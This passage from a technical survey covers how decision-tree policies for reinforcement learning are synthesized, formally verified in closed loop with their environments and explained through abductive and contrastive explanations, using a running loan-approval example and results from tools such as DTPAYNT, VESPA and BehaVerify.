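None of these methods guarantees a good return or the smallest possible tree. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina) adds that reinforcement learning may struggle when rewards are rare, because the agent gets little feedback on what to improve.

### Synthesis from a known model

If the full MDP is known, a program can calculate a policy's expected return instead of estimating it from practice runs. Andriushchenko and colleagues illustrate this with a small maze in which a robot slips into a neighboring cell 10% of the time. The best policy takes 12.8 steps on average to reach the exit, and representing it as a tree requires depth 4. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps on average.

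Tools such as dtControl start from a finished policy and build a tree that represents it. They are fast but do not check whether another policy would give a smaller tree. On one benchmark, the optimal policy that a standard program computed did not fit in a tree of depth 5, but another optimal policy fit in a tree of depth 2.

The tool by Andriushchenko and colleagues, DTPAYNT, searches over trees and policies together. It starts with the family of all trees up to a given depth and proceeds as follows:

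1. Calculate the best policy that uses, in each state, any action that at least one tree in the family would choose there. Different states may borrow from different trees, so the value of this policy is an upper bound for the family.
2. If the bound is no better than the best tree found so far, discard the family.
3. Otherwise, use an SMT solver to check whether a single tree in the family represents the policy. If so, save that tree and finish with the family.
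4. If no tree does, split the family in two, for example by restricting one node's threshold to lower or higher values, and repeat.

This search is sound and complete, so it finds the best tree of the given depth if it runs to the end. But the problem is NP-hard, and most runs in the experiments reached the 20-minute limit first. Even then, the calculated return of the tree is reliable for the model, but it is unknown whether a better tree of that depth exists.

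In the main comparison, DTPAYNT performed about as well as OMDT, an earlier tool that encodes the whole problem as one MILP, on the smaller models. On the larger models, which had up to 10,000 states, DTPAYNT usually found much better trees. Compared with dtControl, DTPAYNT often produced a much smaller tree with a slightly lower return. In one case, the tree was 38 times smaller and kept 93% of the possible improvement over random actions.

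For harder models, it can help to use DTPAYNT and dtControl together. For a network protocol with 1.5 million states, DTPAYNT alone found no small tree that performed well. dtControl produced a tree with 236 inner nodes, and DTPAYNT then replaced 24 parts of it with smaller ones. After half an hour, 22 inner nodes remained, with a loss of about 1%. The tree for a model with only 23,000 states was harder to compress, shrinking from 841 inner nodes to 452, so the number of states is a poor predictor of how complex a good policy has to be.

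Some of the very small trees depend on a rule that isn't visible in the tree. If a leaf selects an action that is unavailable in the current state, the policy picks an available one at random. For a model with a million states, DTPAYNT found an optimal tree with no tests, while dtControl's had 393,000 inner nodes. DTPAYNT's tree is a single leaf that selects one action, and the random rule applies wherever that action is unavailable. A reader or verifier has to account for this rule, or they will analyze a different policy.

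### Trees that work in several environments

A calculated return applies only to the model used in the calculation. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*, look for a tree that reaches a required return ν in every one of a set of models:

$$\exists\, \text{tree } \pi \;\; \forall\, \text{environment } e : \; V(\pi, e) \ge \nu.$$

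A lender could use this form to ask for one approval policy that stays profitable in a boom and in a recession.

The tool builds the tree one choice at a time. After each choice, it calculates the best return that any completion could still achieve, and if that is below the required return ν, it rejects all completions at once. When it has a complete tree, it searches for an environment in which the tree fails. Any such environment rules out that tree and possibly others, and the search continues. If no candidates remain, the tool has proved that no tree of that size meets the requirement.

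The tool solved 77 of 112 such problems within 30 minutes each, while a method using a single large SMT formula solved 24. In one problem, a robot has to collect four rocks on a 6 × 6 grid without knowing where they are. An earlier algorithm had failed to find any policy that works for all positions. Heck and colleagues found a tree that does, with two tests and three leaves, and proved that no smaller tree works. The robot slips to the left of its direction of travel 10% of the time, and the policy relies on these slips to move the robot in a spiral through the whole grid. The guarantee covers every rock position in the set, but it does not extend to a robot with better grip, which might never leave its track.

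For models too large for any of these calculations, Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *1–2–3–Go!*, solve small versions and learn a tree from the solutions. In one example, an agent passes through k blocks in a row, and the right action depends only on its position within the current block. A tree with one test describes the best policy for any k, while a table would need 2k + 3 entries. Azeem and colleagues found that the learned trees mostly come close to the optimum where they could calculate it. They note that no guarantee is possible in principle for larger versions.

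### Search with only a simulator

Some systems can be simulated even when their equations are unknown or too complicated. For these systems, Demirović and colleagues search for the best tree, provided that the simulator is deterministic, meaning that the same start state and actions always lead to the same result. The user chooses a finite list of thresholds for each feature and a set of start states, and the program simulates every tree up to a given size.

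Skipping trees that would behave identically makes this practical. Suppose the root tests whether a feature is at least 1, and the smallest value that passed this test during the run was 2.3. Raising the threshold to 2 would not change any test result, so the run would be identical, and the program can skip to the next threshold above 2.3. The program also stops a run as soon as the tree being tested can no longer beat the best one so far.

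For trees of depth 2 on cart-pole, skipping reduced the number of trees to run from 2.2 million to 49,000 and the time from 3.1 to 0.2 seconds. At depth 3 with 20 thresholds per feature, the search took five to eight minutes on average in three control problems. The search usually took longer with more thresholds, but cart-pole took 24 minutes with 10 thresholds per feature and 5 minutes with 20. The finer grid sometimes contained a perfect tree that the program found early.

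The resulting tree is provably the best one for the listed thresholds and start states. If the lender listed only incomes of 20, 40 and 60, the search would never try a threshold of 30. Similarly, a tree that works from 100 start states may fail from a state between them, as happened in the toy Pong counterexample, where the tree won every test game but lost from a start that no test had covered.

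### Converting a network exactly

A proof about a tree also applies to a network if the two choose the same action for every possible input. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) constructs such a tree from the network's weights.

The method works for networks whose neurons each calculate a weighted sum of their inputs and output the larger of that sum and zero. For any fixed set of neurons that output zero, the whole network is a linear function. The tree's upper tests determine which neurons output zero, one neuron at a time, and its lower tests find the action with the highest score. In the paper's small example, the only inner neuron outputs max(0, x), action 1 has a fixed score of 0.001, and action 3's score is the neuron's output. The tree first tests whether x ≤ 0 and, if not, whether x ≤ 0.001. It selects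 action 3 only if both answers are no.

Testing every neuron on every branch would make the tree enormous, so before adding a test, the algorithm uses linear programs to check whether both answers are still possible, and omits the test if they aren't. For a fixed number of inputs, layers and actions, the size of the tree then grows at most polynomially with the width of the layers, but the exponent increases with the number of inputs. With two hidden layers, doubling the width multiplies the bound by 2⁸, or 256, for four inputs, and by 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, for seven inputs, as in the Pong experiment.

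The trees' tests compare weighted sums of features with a threshold, so a checker has to solve linear programs instead of comparing intervals. The trees are also hard to read, but their purpose is verification. Chang and colleagues suggest leaving the network in control and using the tree only for the proof. With the tree, verification was up to 21 times faster for a car that has to climb a hill, a problem with two inputs, and up to twice as fast for cart-pole, which has four.

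The proof of equality assumes exact real arithmetic. A running network rounds its calculations, so it may choose a different action from the tree when two scores are almost equal.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it needs | Tree size | Return | Guarantee before any safety check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (VIPER) | a trained network and a simulator | 3 to 9,757 nodes in the experiments | equal to the network's on Pong and cart-pole, 4% lower on half-cheetah | none |
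| Direct reinforcement learning | a simulator | often limited by the user | depends on training | none |
| Synthesis from a model | the complete MDP | often a few dozen inner nodes or fewer | often close to the optimum | calculated return in the model; best tree of its depth if the search finishes |
| Black-box search | a deterministic simulator | up to depth 3 in the experiments | best possible under the chosen limits | optimal for the listed thresholds and start states |
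| Exact conversion | the network's weights | grows steeply with the number of inputs | identical to the network's | same action as the network for every input |

If a good model is available and a small tree is enough, synthesis gives the most information about the policy. Imitation is more practical for large problems without a model, but any guarantees must come from later checks. Exact conversion is the only one of these methods for which a proof about the tree also applies to an existing network, but the number of inputs limits it to small problems.

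A guarantee about the return guarantees safety only if the reward expresses safety. The first cart-pole controllers earned the maximum reward but were still unstable. In synthesis, the designer can make the objective the probability of reaching the goal without entering a forbidden state. The calculated value is then a safety result, and a value of 0.97 means that even the chosen tree fails in 3% of runs of the model.

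## Checking a tree policy together with its environment

A policy and its environment form a closed loop. The policy π maps the current state $s_t$ to an action, and the environment f turns the state and the action into the next state:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t)).$$

The lender's tree and its returning customers form such a loop. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates step-wise checks, which cover one decision at a time, from multi-step checks, which cover whole runs. Most of the tools it lists are step-wise, but a policy that is robust at every step can still become unsafe as small errors add up. The survey is about neural networks, but the distinction applies equally to trees.

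Two multi-step properties come up most often. Invariance means that no run from the start set $S_0$ leaves a safe set within n steps:

$$\forall s_0 \in S_0 \;\; \forall t \le n : \; s_t \in S_{\text{safe}}.$$

Bounded reachability means that every run gets to a goal set within n steps:

$$\forall s_0 \in S_0 \;\; \exists t \le n : \; s_t \in S_{\text{goal}}.$$

A run violates invariance as soon as it leaves the safe set. It violates bounded reachability only if it fails to reach the goal within n steps, so the mistake that caused the violation may have occurred many steps earlier.

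Many papers combine reaching a goal and avoiding unsafe states in a reach-avoid property, but they define it differently. In *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* by Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), every run must reach the goal and stay out of an error set until then. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* by Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) only requires that no run enters an unsafe state before reaching the goal, so a robot that drives in circles forever counts as safe if it never enters an unsafe state.

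### How hard the problem is

Checking the robustness of a single tree takes time proportional to its size, but checking the same tree in a closed loop is much harder. Schilling and colleagues prove that the reach-avoid problem is undecidable if the number of steps is unlimited, so no algorithm can solve it for every tree. With a limit on the number of steps, it is PSPACE-complete. Both results hold even in the simplest environments, where each action adds a fixed list of numbers to the state. For example, a loan might always add 0.1 to the customer's debt.

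The undecidability proof builds a tree that runs a program for a two-counter machine, which has two whole-number counters and a numbered list of instructions. An instruction can add one to a counter, subtract one, jump to another instruction if a counter is zero, or stop. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it ever stops.

The state has three variables, one for each counter and one for the number of the current instruction. The upper part of the tree finds the current instruction by testing whether its number is at most 1, at most 2, and so on. Suppose instruction 2 is "if the first counter is zero, jump to 5". The tree then tests whether the first counter is at most 0. If it is, the tree reaches a leaf that adds 3 to the instruction number. Otherwise, it reaches a leaf that adds 1. The stop instruction sets the number to 0, which is the goal, so the closed loop reaches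 the goal exactly when the program stops.

This proof needs counters that can grow without limit. If every variable has a finite range of whole numbers, there are finitely many states, and a checker can in principle explore them all.

To prove the PSPACE result, Schilling and colleagues first show that a checker that is allowed to guess needs little memory. It can guess a start state and simulate the run, storing only the current state and a step counter. Twenty bits are enough to count a million steps, so the run can be exponentially long without needing much memory. Savitch's theorem shows how to replace the guessing with a systematic search that uses only moderately more memory.

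The paper then shows that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE by having the tree simulate a Turing machine that can use only the tape cells containing its input. Deciding whether such a machine accepts its input is a known PSPACE-complete problem. One state variable per cell stores the symbol in it, and two more store the machine's internal state and head position. The tree tests the internal state, the head position and the symbol there, and the leaf it reaches adds the numbers needed to update the variables. The paper gives the tree's size as a sum of the numbers of states, symbols and cells, but its example with 3 states, 4 symbols and 3 cells has 36 leaves, which is their product. The proof still works because the product is also polynomial.

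Schilling and colleagues point out that neural network controllers can also simulate any computer. Worst-case theory therefore gives no reason to prefer trees in a closed loop, and only practical results could show an advantage.

### Unrolling the steps into one formula

With a fixed number of steps, a solver can search for a violation of invariance using one copy of the state per step:

$$s_0 \in S_0 \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{t=0}^{n-1} s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t)) \;\wedge\; \bigvee_{t=0}^{n} s_t \notin S_{\text{safe}}.$$

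Any solution is a run that violates the property. Bastani and colleagues obtained their ten-step cart-pole proof this way.

The number of steps is the main obstacle. A tree with three leaves allows up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of leaves in ten steps, and about 10⁹⁵ in 200. The solver also has to handle the equations of motion. In addition, the formula covers only the moments at which the policy acts, so it can miss safety violations between them. Schilling and colleagues give the example of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that leaves its safety corridor after one such moment and is back inside by the next.

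### Propagating sets of states

Instead of searching for a single run, a verifier can compute all reachable states one step at a time. The leaf boxes split the current set into pieces, and everything in a piece moves under the same action. If leaf j has box $R_j$ and action $a_j$, the sets after one more step are

$$\mathcal{S}_{i+1} = \bigcup_{b \in \mathcal{S}_i} \bigcup_{j} \left\{ \hat{f}(b \cap R_j,\, a_j) \right\}.$$

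Here $\hat{f}$ is a version of the environment for whole sets. Its result may be too large but never too small.

In this example, returning customers have an income of 40, and the loan tree approves them if their debt is at most 0.6. An approved loan adds 0.1 to the debt. We assume that a refused customer pays off a quarter of their debt before returning the next year. The customers start with debts between 0.52 and 0.76.

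In the first year, the tree splits this range at 0.6. It gives loans to customers with debts up to 0.6, who return with debts of 0.62 to 0.70. It refuses the others, who return with debts of 0.45 to 0.57. In the second year, each of these new ranges lies entirely in one leaf box, so neither needs splitting. The tree refuses everyone in the higher range, whose debts fall to between 0.465 and 0.525, and approves everyone in the lower range, whose debts rise to between 0.55 and 0.67.

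A verifier that uses interval arithmetic gets a less precise result, because it calculates the range of a formula from the ranges of its parts. For "debt minus a quarter of debt", it subtracts the largest possible repayment, 0.19, from the smallest debt, 0.60, and the smallest repayment, 0.15, from the largest debt, 0.76. The resulting range of 0.41 to 0.61 is too wide, because nobody with a debt of 0.60 repays 0.19.

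| Customers | Exact debts | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in year 1 | 0.62 to 0.70 | 0.62 to 0.70 |
| Refused in year 1 | 0.45 to 0.57 | 0.41 to 0.61 |
| Approved, then refused | 0.465 to 0.525 | 0.445 to 0.545 |
| Refused, then approved | 0.55 to 0.67 | 0.51 to 0.70 |
| Refused twice | none | 0.4475 to 0.46 |

The last row is a false alarm. The range for refused customers extends slightly past 0.6, so the tree splits it and refuses the part above the threshold. As a result, the verifier, which is sound but incomplete, can't prove that every customer qualifies for a loan by the second year, even though they all do.

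Splitting the start set more finely solves the problem here. Refused customers who start below 0.68 get a computed range of 0.43 to 0.53, and those who start above it get 0.49 to 0.59, so both groups qualify. Rewriting the formula as "0.75 × debt" would also work, but nonlinear equations with several interacting variables usually have no such shortcut.

The same imprecise ranges are enough to prove invariance. From debts of 0.41 to 0.76, approvals lead to debts of 0.51 to 0.70 and refusals to a computed range of 0.41 to 0.61. Both lie inside the original range, so no customer's debt ever exceeds 0.76. Finding a set that no step can leave is one way to prove a property for unlimited time, even though undecidability means that no method can settle every case.

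### Continuous time

A drone keeps moving between decisions. Schilling and colleagues model this motion with differential equations, and the policy picks an action at fixed intervals and holds it until the next decision. Their algorithm repeatedly uses the tree to split a set of states by the action that applies, then calculates which states each part can reach during the next interval.

Taylor models represent the motion between decisions. Each describes a set of states with a polynomial and an interval that bounds the remaining error. Evaluating the model over the whole time between two decisions gives a set that contains every state the system passes through, including any briefly outside the corridor. Evaluating it at the end of that time gives the starting set for the next decision.

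Most of the error comes from the tree. To decide whether a set crosses a threshold, the algorithm encloses the set in a box. If the box lies on one side of the threshold, the original set continues down that branch unchanged. If the box crosses the threshold, the algorithm cuts the box in two and continues with both parts, which usually contain states outside the original set. These errors add up over time. If all the leaves that a set can reach have the same action, the algorithm doesn't need to cut. The effort therefore depends less on the tree's size than on how often the reachable sets cross a border between actions.

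The experiments used trees trained to imitate neural networks and ran on a laptop. In Acrobot, a two-link pendulum has to swing up to a given height, and in mountain-car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley.

| System | Nodes | Depth | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 177 | 10 | 84 s |
| Cart-pole | 5 | 2 | 15 s |
| Acrobot, two trees | 7 and 9 | 2 and 3 | 101 s and 113 s |
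| Mountain-car | 9 | 3 | 7 s |

Elsewhere the paper gives longer times for some of these proofs, such as 6.5 minutes for the quadrotor. An earlier proof for the network that the quadrotor tree imitates took longer still, though it used a different tool. It required splitting the start set into 16 parts, which took 10 to 59 minutes each.

The cart-pole tree has only two tests. It pushes the cart left if the pole leans or moves left beyond a small threshold, and right otherwise. The algorithm found that from some point on, no new combinations of angle and angular velocity appear, so the tree keeps the pole nearly upright forever. The proof does not cover the cart's position, which the tree never tests, so the cart could roll any distance.

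Schilling and colleagues also translated their systems into hybrid automata, a standard format for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches, and ran an existing verifier on them. For cart-pole, it analyzed four control periods in 22 seconds, then got stuck in the fifth, the first in which it had to split a set. The translation turns the tree into long conditions on the switches between actions, so the verifier can no longer follow only the few branches that a set takes. But in a preliminary attempt, the new algorithm could not verify a cart-pole that starts with the pole hanging down.

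### Retraining a policy on its counterexamples

When verification fails, *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses the failed proof to improve the tree. The method propagates sets in discrete time, finds where the policy can first go wrong, and trains it further from states shortly before that point. It starts with single trees of depth 7 trained with SYMPOL.

VESPA can represent sets as boxes or as zonotopes. A zonotope is a center c plus a combination of directions, the columns of a matrix G:

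$$Z = \{\, c + Gz : z \in [-1,1]^m \,\}.$$

Suppose position and velocity both range from 0 to 1, and each step adds the velocity to the position. After one step, the possible states form a slanted parallelogram, which a zonotope represents exactly. The smallest box around it is twice as large and includes impossible states, such as a position of 2 with a velocity of 0. However, boxes are easier to split, because cutting one at a threshold gives two boxes. A test such as "position ≤ 1.5" cuts a corner off the parallelogram and leaves a shape that isn't a zonotope, so the verifier has to enclose it in a larger zonotope.

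König and colleagues use zonotopes for mountain-car, because position and velocity are closely linked, and boxes for cart-pole, because the policy often switches actions and the sets need many cuts. To save memory, VESPA drops any set that lies inside another set with the same action. It also rounds every bound outward, so its safety proofs account for rounding errors in the verifier's calculations.

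VESPA records the actions that led to each set and traces the violating part back through them, because starting the training at a violation, when the pole has already fallen, would be pointless. It goes back 10 steps for cart-pole and all 200 for mountain-car, where the verifier can detect only at the end that the car has missed the goal. In the new training runs, half the episodes start in these earlier regions and the other half start normally. VESPA then verifies the retrained tree and keeps it only if the result is no worse than before for cart-pole, or better than before for mountain-car.

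König and colleagues also ran the same loop with all episodes starting normally. These runs still used the verifier to accept or reject each new tree, so the comparison isolates the effect of the counterexamples.

| | Before | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: average verified steps | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole: runs proved for all 200 steps | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
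| Cart-pole: average return (maximum 500) | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Mountain-car: runs proved safe | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mountain-car: average return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

For cart-pole, the counterexamples mainly saved time. Two rounds of retraining with them brought the average to at least 85.1 verified steps, which took ten rounds without them. The final figures are lower bounds because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples and in 26 of the 48 without. After the last round, the policy trained with counterexamples was verified for more steps in 14 of 48 pairs and for fewer in 2. The other 32 pairs were equal or impossible to rank.

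König and colleagues point out that they verify about nine times as many steps as earlier work, which verified ten. That comparison does not include Schilling and colleagues' cart-pole proof for unlimited time, which concerned an easier problem. The tree in that proof had two tests and only had to keep the pole up, whereas VESPA's trees are much larger and must also keep the cart on a limited track.

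The longer proofs came with lower returns. König and colleagues suggest that the training episodes were too short, since they ended at step 200 while the return counts up to 500 steps. That can't be the whole explanation, because the runs without counterexamples had the same limit and lost only 19 points on average, compared with 73 for the runs with counterexamples. Episodes that start at counterexamples are even shorter, though, because they last only for the remaining steps.

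For mountain-car, VESPA had to prove that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps from every normal start position. It divided these positions into 16,384 regions and could prove this for an average of 55.7% of them with the original policies. Most runs ended with a complete proof even without counterexamples, so further training guided by the verifier accounts for much of the success. Both methods succeeded in 42 pairs, only training with counterexamples led to a proof in 11, and only normal training did in 4. All 60 runs started from six original training runs, so some of this difference may be chance.

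### High returns and rare failures

A near-perfect return on cart-pole does not guarantee that a tree can be verified as safe over many steps, even though the reward counts the steps until the first violation. König and colleagues tested this on three trees trained with VIPER and three with SYMPOL, all with returns of at least 490 out of 500. All six passed a ten-step check like the one by Bastani and colleagues, but none could be verified for 200 steps, and one could be verified for only 27.

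A failed proof could be a false alarm, so König and colleagues also looked for actual failures. One VIPER tree of depth 10 dropped the pole or left the track from only 12 of 10⁸ sampled start states. A test with 1,000 random episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding such a failure. The researchers found failures within 200 steps in 20 of the 21 VIPER trees they trained.

False alarms affect the number of verified steps. For cart-pole, one step typically makes a box at most 0.02% too wide, but even a slight overlap with a neighboring leaf can create a piece that no real run enters, as in the loan example. König and colleagues took the parts of the start set that led to the first violation and divided each into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, every smaller box could be verified past the step where the original proof had failed. The number of verified steps therefore depends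 on the verifier's precision as well as the policy's quality. For mountain-car, false alarms were rare, and 98.6% of the regions without a proof contained a start from which the car missed the goal.

VESPA's proofs also require a known, deterministic model of the environment. They hold for 200 steps, and each check takes more computation with more state variables or a larger tree.

### Grouping states by predicates

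Predicate abstraction reduces a large or infinite state space to a finite number of abstract states. Each abstract state contains all the states that satisfy the same predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions on the state. For the returning customers, the predicates "debt ≤ 0.6" and "debt ≤ 0.8" separate low, medium and high debt.

The abstraction has an arrow from one group to another if at least one state in the first group can lead to the second. A customer with low debt gets a loan and ends up with a debt of at most 0.7, which is low or medium. A customer with medium debt, which is at most 0.8, is refused a loan. Their debt then falls to three quarters of its previous value, which is at most 0.6 and therefore low. No arrow leads from low or medium debt to high, which proves that the debt never exceeds 0.8. This proof is possible because the abstraction includes only the actions that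 the policy chooses. An abstraction of the environment alone would also have to allow a loan at a debt of 0.75, which would raise the debt to 0.85.

A path in the abstraction may not correspond to any real run. For example, there may be arrows from group A to group B and from B to group C, even though the states in B that are reachable from A never lead to C. In that case, the verifier adds a predicate that splits B and tries again. It stops when it finds a real unsafe run or when no unsafe group is reachable.

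Each possible arrow requires a search for a state in which the policy chooses a given action and the next state lies in a given group. Jain and colleagues use Veritas, the best-first search tool for ensembles, for this search. Veritas accepts only boxes as constraints, but planning problems often involve conditions such as y − x = 3, so they build these conditions into the ensemble with extra trees. If a state violates the condition, the extra trees subtract a penalty as large as the whole range of possible scores from the action's score, so the action can't have the highest score. The number of extra trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in a condition, but typical conditions have few variables. Similar penalties exclude actions that are impossible in the current state.

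The test problems included stacking blocks, transporting packages and storing aircraft parts at Airbus. In the Airbus problem, a state is unsafe if every storage rack is full. The policies were random forests and boosted ensembles of 5 to 30 trees that imitate neural networks. Veritas was at least ten times faster than general solvers, except on the smallest block problems, where the MILP solver Gurobi was competitive.

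Jain and colleagues also tried nuXmv, a general model checker (a program that checks a property against all possible runs of a system). Its own version of predicate abstraction ran out of memory on every problem. Its other methods had mixed results, and some beat Veritas when the policy had to choose only among possible actions. The new method was faster than all of them on about half of the problems.

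The ensembles usually performed about as well as the networks they imitated and were often far quicker to verify. In several cases, verifying the ensemble took seconds, while verification of the original network hadn't finished after 12 hours. Imitation can remove a fault as well as add one. In a task where a small robot must not drive into walls, one neural policy was unsafe, but the ensembles trained to imitate it were safe because they turned at the last step before the wall instead of driving on. The researchers call this a coincidence of training.

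### Sets of states as decision diagrams

When all variables are whole numbers within fixed limits, a verifier can store exact sets of states in binary decision diagrams. These resemble the algebraic decision diagrams that XCount uses, but have only two outcomes, "in the set" and "not in the set". If debt is a whole percentage from 0 to 100, it fits in seven bits. The set of debts up to 63% then needs only one test, which checks whether the highest bit is 0. For a fixed order of the bits, each set has exactly one reduced diagram, so a program can immediately tell whether two sets are equal.

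Schubert and Höller (2026), in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, use these diagrams to explore the closed loop:

1. Check whether the current set contains an unsafe state. If so, the policy is unsafe.
2. Remove the goal states, since a run ends there.
3. Divide the remaining states by the action that the policy chooses.
4. Apply each action to its part and combine the results into the next set.
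5. Repeat until no new states appear.

Dividing the states by action is the difficult part, because the choice of action depends on the sum of all the trees. One approach calculates the division for the entire state space in advance. It goes through combinations of branches and stops as soon as the remaining trees can't change which action is chosen. Another approach adds up the trees as algebraic decision diagrams. Its best version does this only for the states in the current set, which avoids work on states that the policy never reaches.

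The comparison with predicate abstraction used 30 policies and allowed 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory for each:

| Problem and policy | Trees × depth | Predicate abstraction | Division in advance, best time | Division at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld 6, forest | 10 × 10 | 2,118 s | 430 s | 12 s |
| Blocksworld 6, boosted | 20 × 8 | 3,153 s | not solved | 138 s |
| Blocksworld 8, boosted | 30 × 8 | 12,140 s | not solved | 1,459 s |
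| Transport, boosted | 10 × 4 | 1,075 s | 3 s | 2 s |
| Transport, forest | 20 × 15 | not solved | 3,472 s | not solved |

Dividing the states at each step solved 27 of the 30 problems and predicate abstraction solved 26, so its advantage was mainly speed. The variants of symbolic search together solved 29, because dividing the states in advance worked for two forests of depth 15 that the other methods did not solve. For the remaining policy, the search proved only that no run becomes unsafe within 28 steps.

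Symbolic search needs no refinement and gives no false alarms, but it requires every variable to be an integer with a finite range. Predicate abstraction also works with real-valued variables, as in the robot problem. Set propagation is better suited to the nonlinear equations of systems such as cart-pole or a quadrotor.

### Behavior trees

Behavior trees are a different kind of tree policy, common in robotics and video games. Their inner nodes direct the flow of control instead of comparing features with thresholds. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. At each signal, called a tick, the tree runs from the root, and every node it visits returns "success", "failure" or "running". A sequence node runs its children in order until one doesn't succeed, and a selector node runs them in order until one doesn't fail. The leaves check conditions or perform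 actions. So one tick can visit many leaves, whereas an input to a decision tree reaches exactly one. The nodes also share a memory that can change during the tick, so leaf boxes are not enough to describe what the tree does.

Verification tools usually translate the tree and its environment into the language of a model checker. Users state properties in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The first version of *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska and Johnson, 2022) translated trees for the model checker nuXmv and handled a model with over 100 nodes. A simple translation treats every visit to a node as a separate step, while the newer version of BehaVerify combines a whole tick, or one pass through the tree, into one step. This reduces two ticks of a small drone controller from 15 steps to 2. In *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* (2024), nuXmv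 checked a tree with 20,000 nodes in 32 seconds, excluding translation, but the system had only about 20,000 reachable states. Other tools use other formal languages. For example, *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) presents an automatic translation of any behavior tree into a formal model. When Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt a drone example from another tool, BT2Fiacre, they found a previously unreported violation of the rule that gives priority to the battery.

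## Query languages for explaining a tree's decisions

The checks described so far establish whether a tree has some general property, but a person who receives a loan decision usually wants to know why the tree made that particular decision.

The path to a leaf can include tests that aren't needed to explain the decision. An applicant with an income of 20, debt of 0.3 and an age of 40 takes the "yes" branch at n1 and n2 and the "no" branch at n3, and L2 approves the loan. This path tests all three features. With an income above 30, the same applicant would reach L4, which also approves because the debt is below 0.6. The applicant's debt and age alone guarantee approval, so the income test is redundant as an explanation. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva wrote *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* about this problem.

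### Abductive and contrastive explanations

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of feature values that by itself guarantees the decision. "Debt 0.3 and age 40" is one for the approved applicant, because dropping either value would allow a denial. *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "weak abductive explanation" for a set that guarantees the decision but may contain superfluous values. The whole path is an example. Other papers use the name "sufficient reason".

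A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the decision. The approved applicant has two, debt and age, because changing either alone can lead to a denial.

The leaf boxes give both kinds. For each leaf with the opposite output, one lists the features in which the applicant lies outside the box:

| Applicant | Decision | Features outside each opposing leaf | Contrastive explanations | Abductive explanations |
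|---|---|---|---|---|
| income 20, debt 0.3, age 40 | approve | L1: age; L3: debt; L6: income, debt | {age}, {debt} | {debt, age} |
| income 20, debt 0.7, age 22 | deny | L2: debt, age; L4: income, debt | {debt, age}, {income, debt} | {debt}, {income, age} |

Changing every feature in a leaf's list moves the applicant into that leaf, so the contrastive explanations are the lists that contain no shorter list. Keeping at least one feature in a leaf's list unchanged keeps the applicant out of that leaf, so an abductive explanation must include at least one feature from every list.

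The denied applicant's path tests only income and debt. Debt alone is enough for the denial, so the path again contains a redundant feature. But income and age together also guarantee the denial, whatever the debt, and the path never tests age. A lender who reads out the path would mention income, which is unnecessary given the debt, and omit age, which is part of another valid explanation.

Arenas and colleagues also define necessary features, which appear in every abductive explanation, and relevant features, which appear in at least one. For the approved applicant, debt and age are both necessary and relevant. For the denied applicant, all three features are relevant and none is necessary.

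As in the earlier checks, the method must first discard empty leaves. If L5 stayed in the list, it would seem that the denied applicant could get approved by changing income alone, and debt would no longer count as a sufficient explanation.

### Finding one explanation and finding a smallest one

A program can find one abductive explanation by starting with all the applicant's feature values and trying to drop them one at a time. It drops a value only if the remaining ones still rule out every leaf with the opposite output. One pass is enough, because a value the program has to keep is still needed after it drops others. With m leaves and d features, this takes about m·d² steps, or 400,000 for a tree with 1,000 leaves and 20 features.

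The result depends on the order in which values are tried. For the denied applicant, trying income first leads to {debt}, while trying debt first leads to {income, age}. Both sets are minimal because neither contains an unnecessary value, but only {debt} has the fewest possible values.

Finding a smallest abductive explanation is much harder. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2020 result by Pablo Barceló and colleagues that checking whether a given explanation is a smallest one is coNP-complete for decision trees. In a coNP problem, a "no" answer is quick to confirm, in this case with a smaller explanation. The difficulty comes from having to pick the fewest features so that every list contains at least one. This is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard.

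A smallest contrastive explanation is easy to find. Each leaf with a different decision gives a list of the features that must change to reach it, and the shortest such list is the explanation. Changing the decision requires reaching only one of these leaves, whereas guaranteeing the current decision requires excluding all of them.

### Explanations as formulas

Researchers have proposed many other kinds of explanation. Two examples from the 2023 paper by Arenas and colleagues are the largest number of features one can change without altering the decision, and the determinant feature set, a set of features whose values determine the decision for every input. Writing a separate program for each kind would be laborious, and users may want to combine several. A query language lets users describe the explanation they want as a formula, which a general program then evaluates, much as SQL does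 for databases.

Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, introduced such a language called FOIL, for "first-order interpretability logic". It covers models with yes-or-no features and two classes. Its variables range over partial inputs, in which each feature has the value 1, 0 or ⊥, meaning "undefined". FOIL has two basic predicates:

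- Pos(x) is true if x is a complete input that the model classifies as positive.
- x ⊆ y is true if y agrees with x on every feature that x defines.

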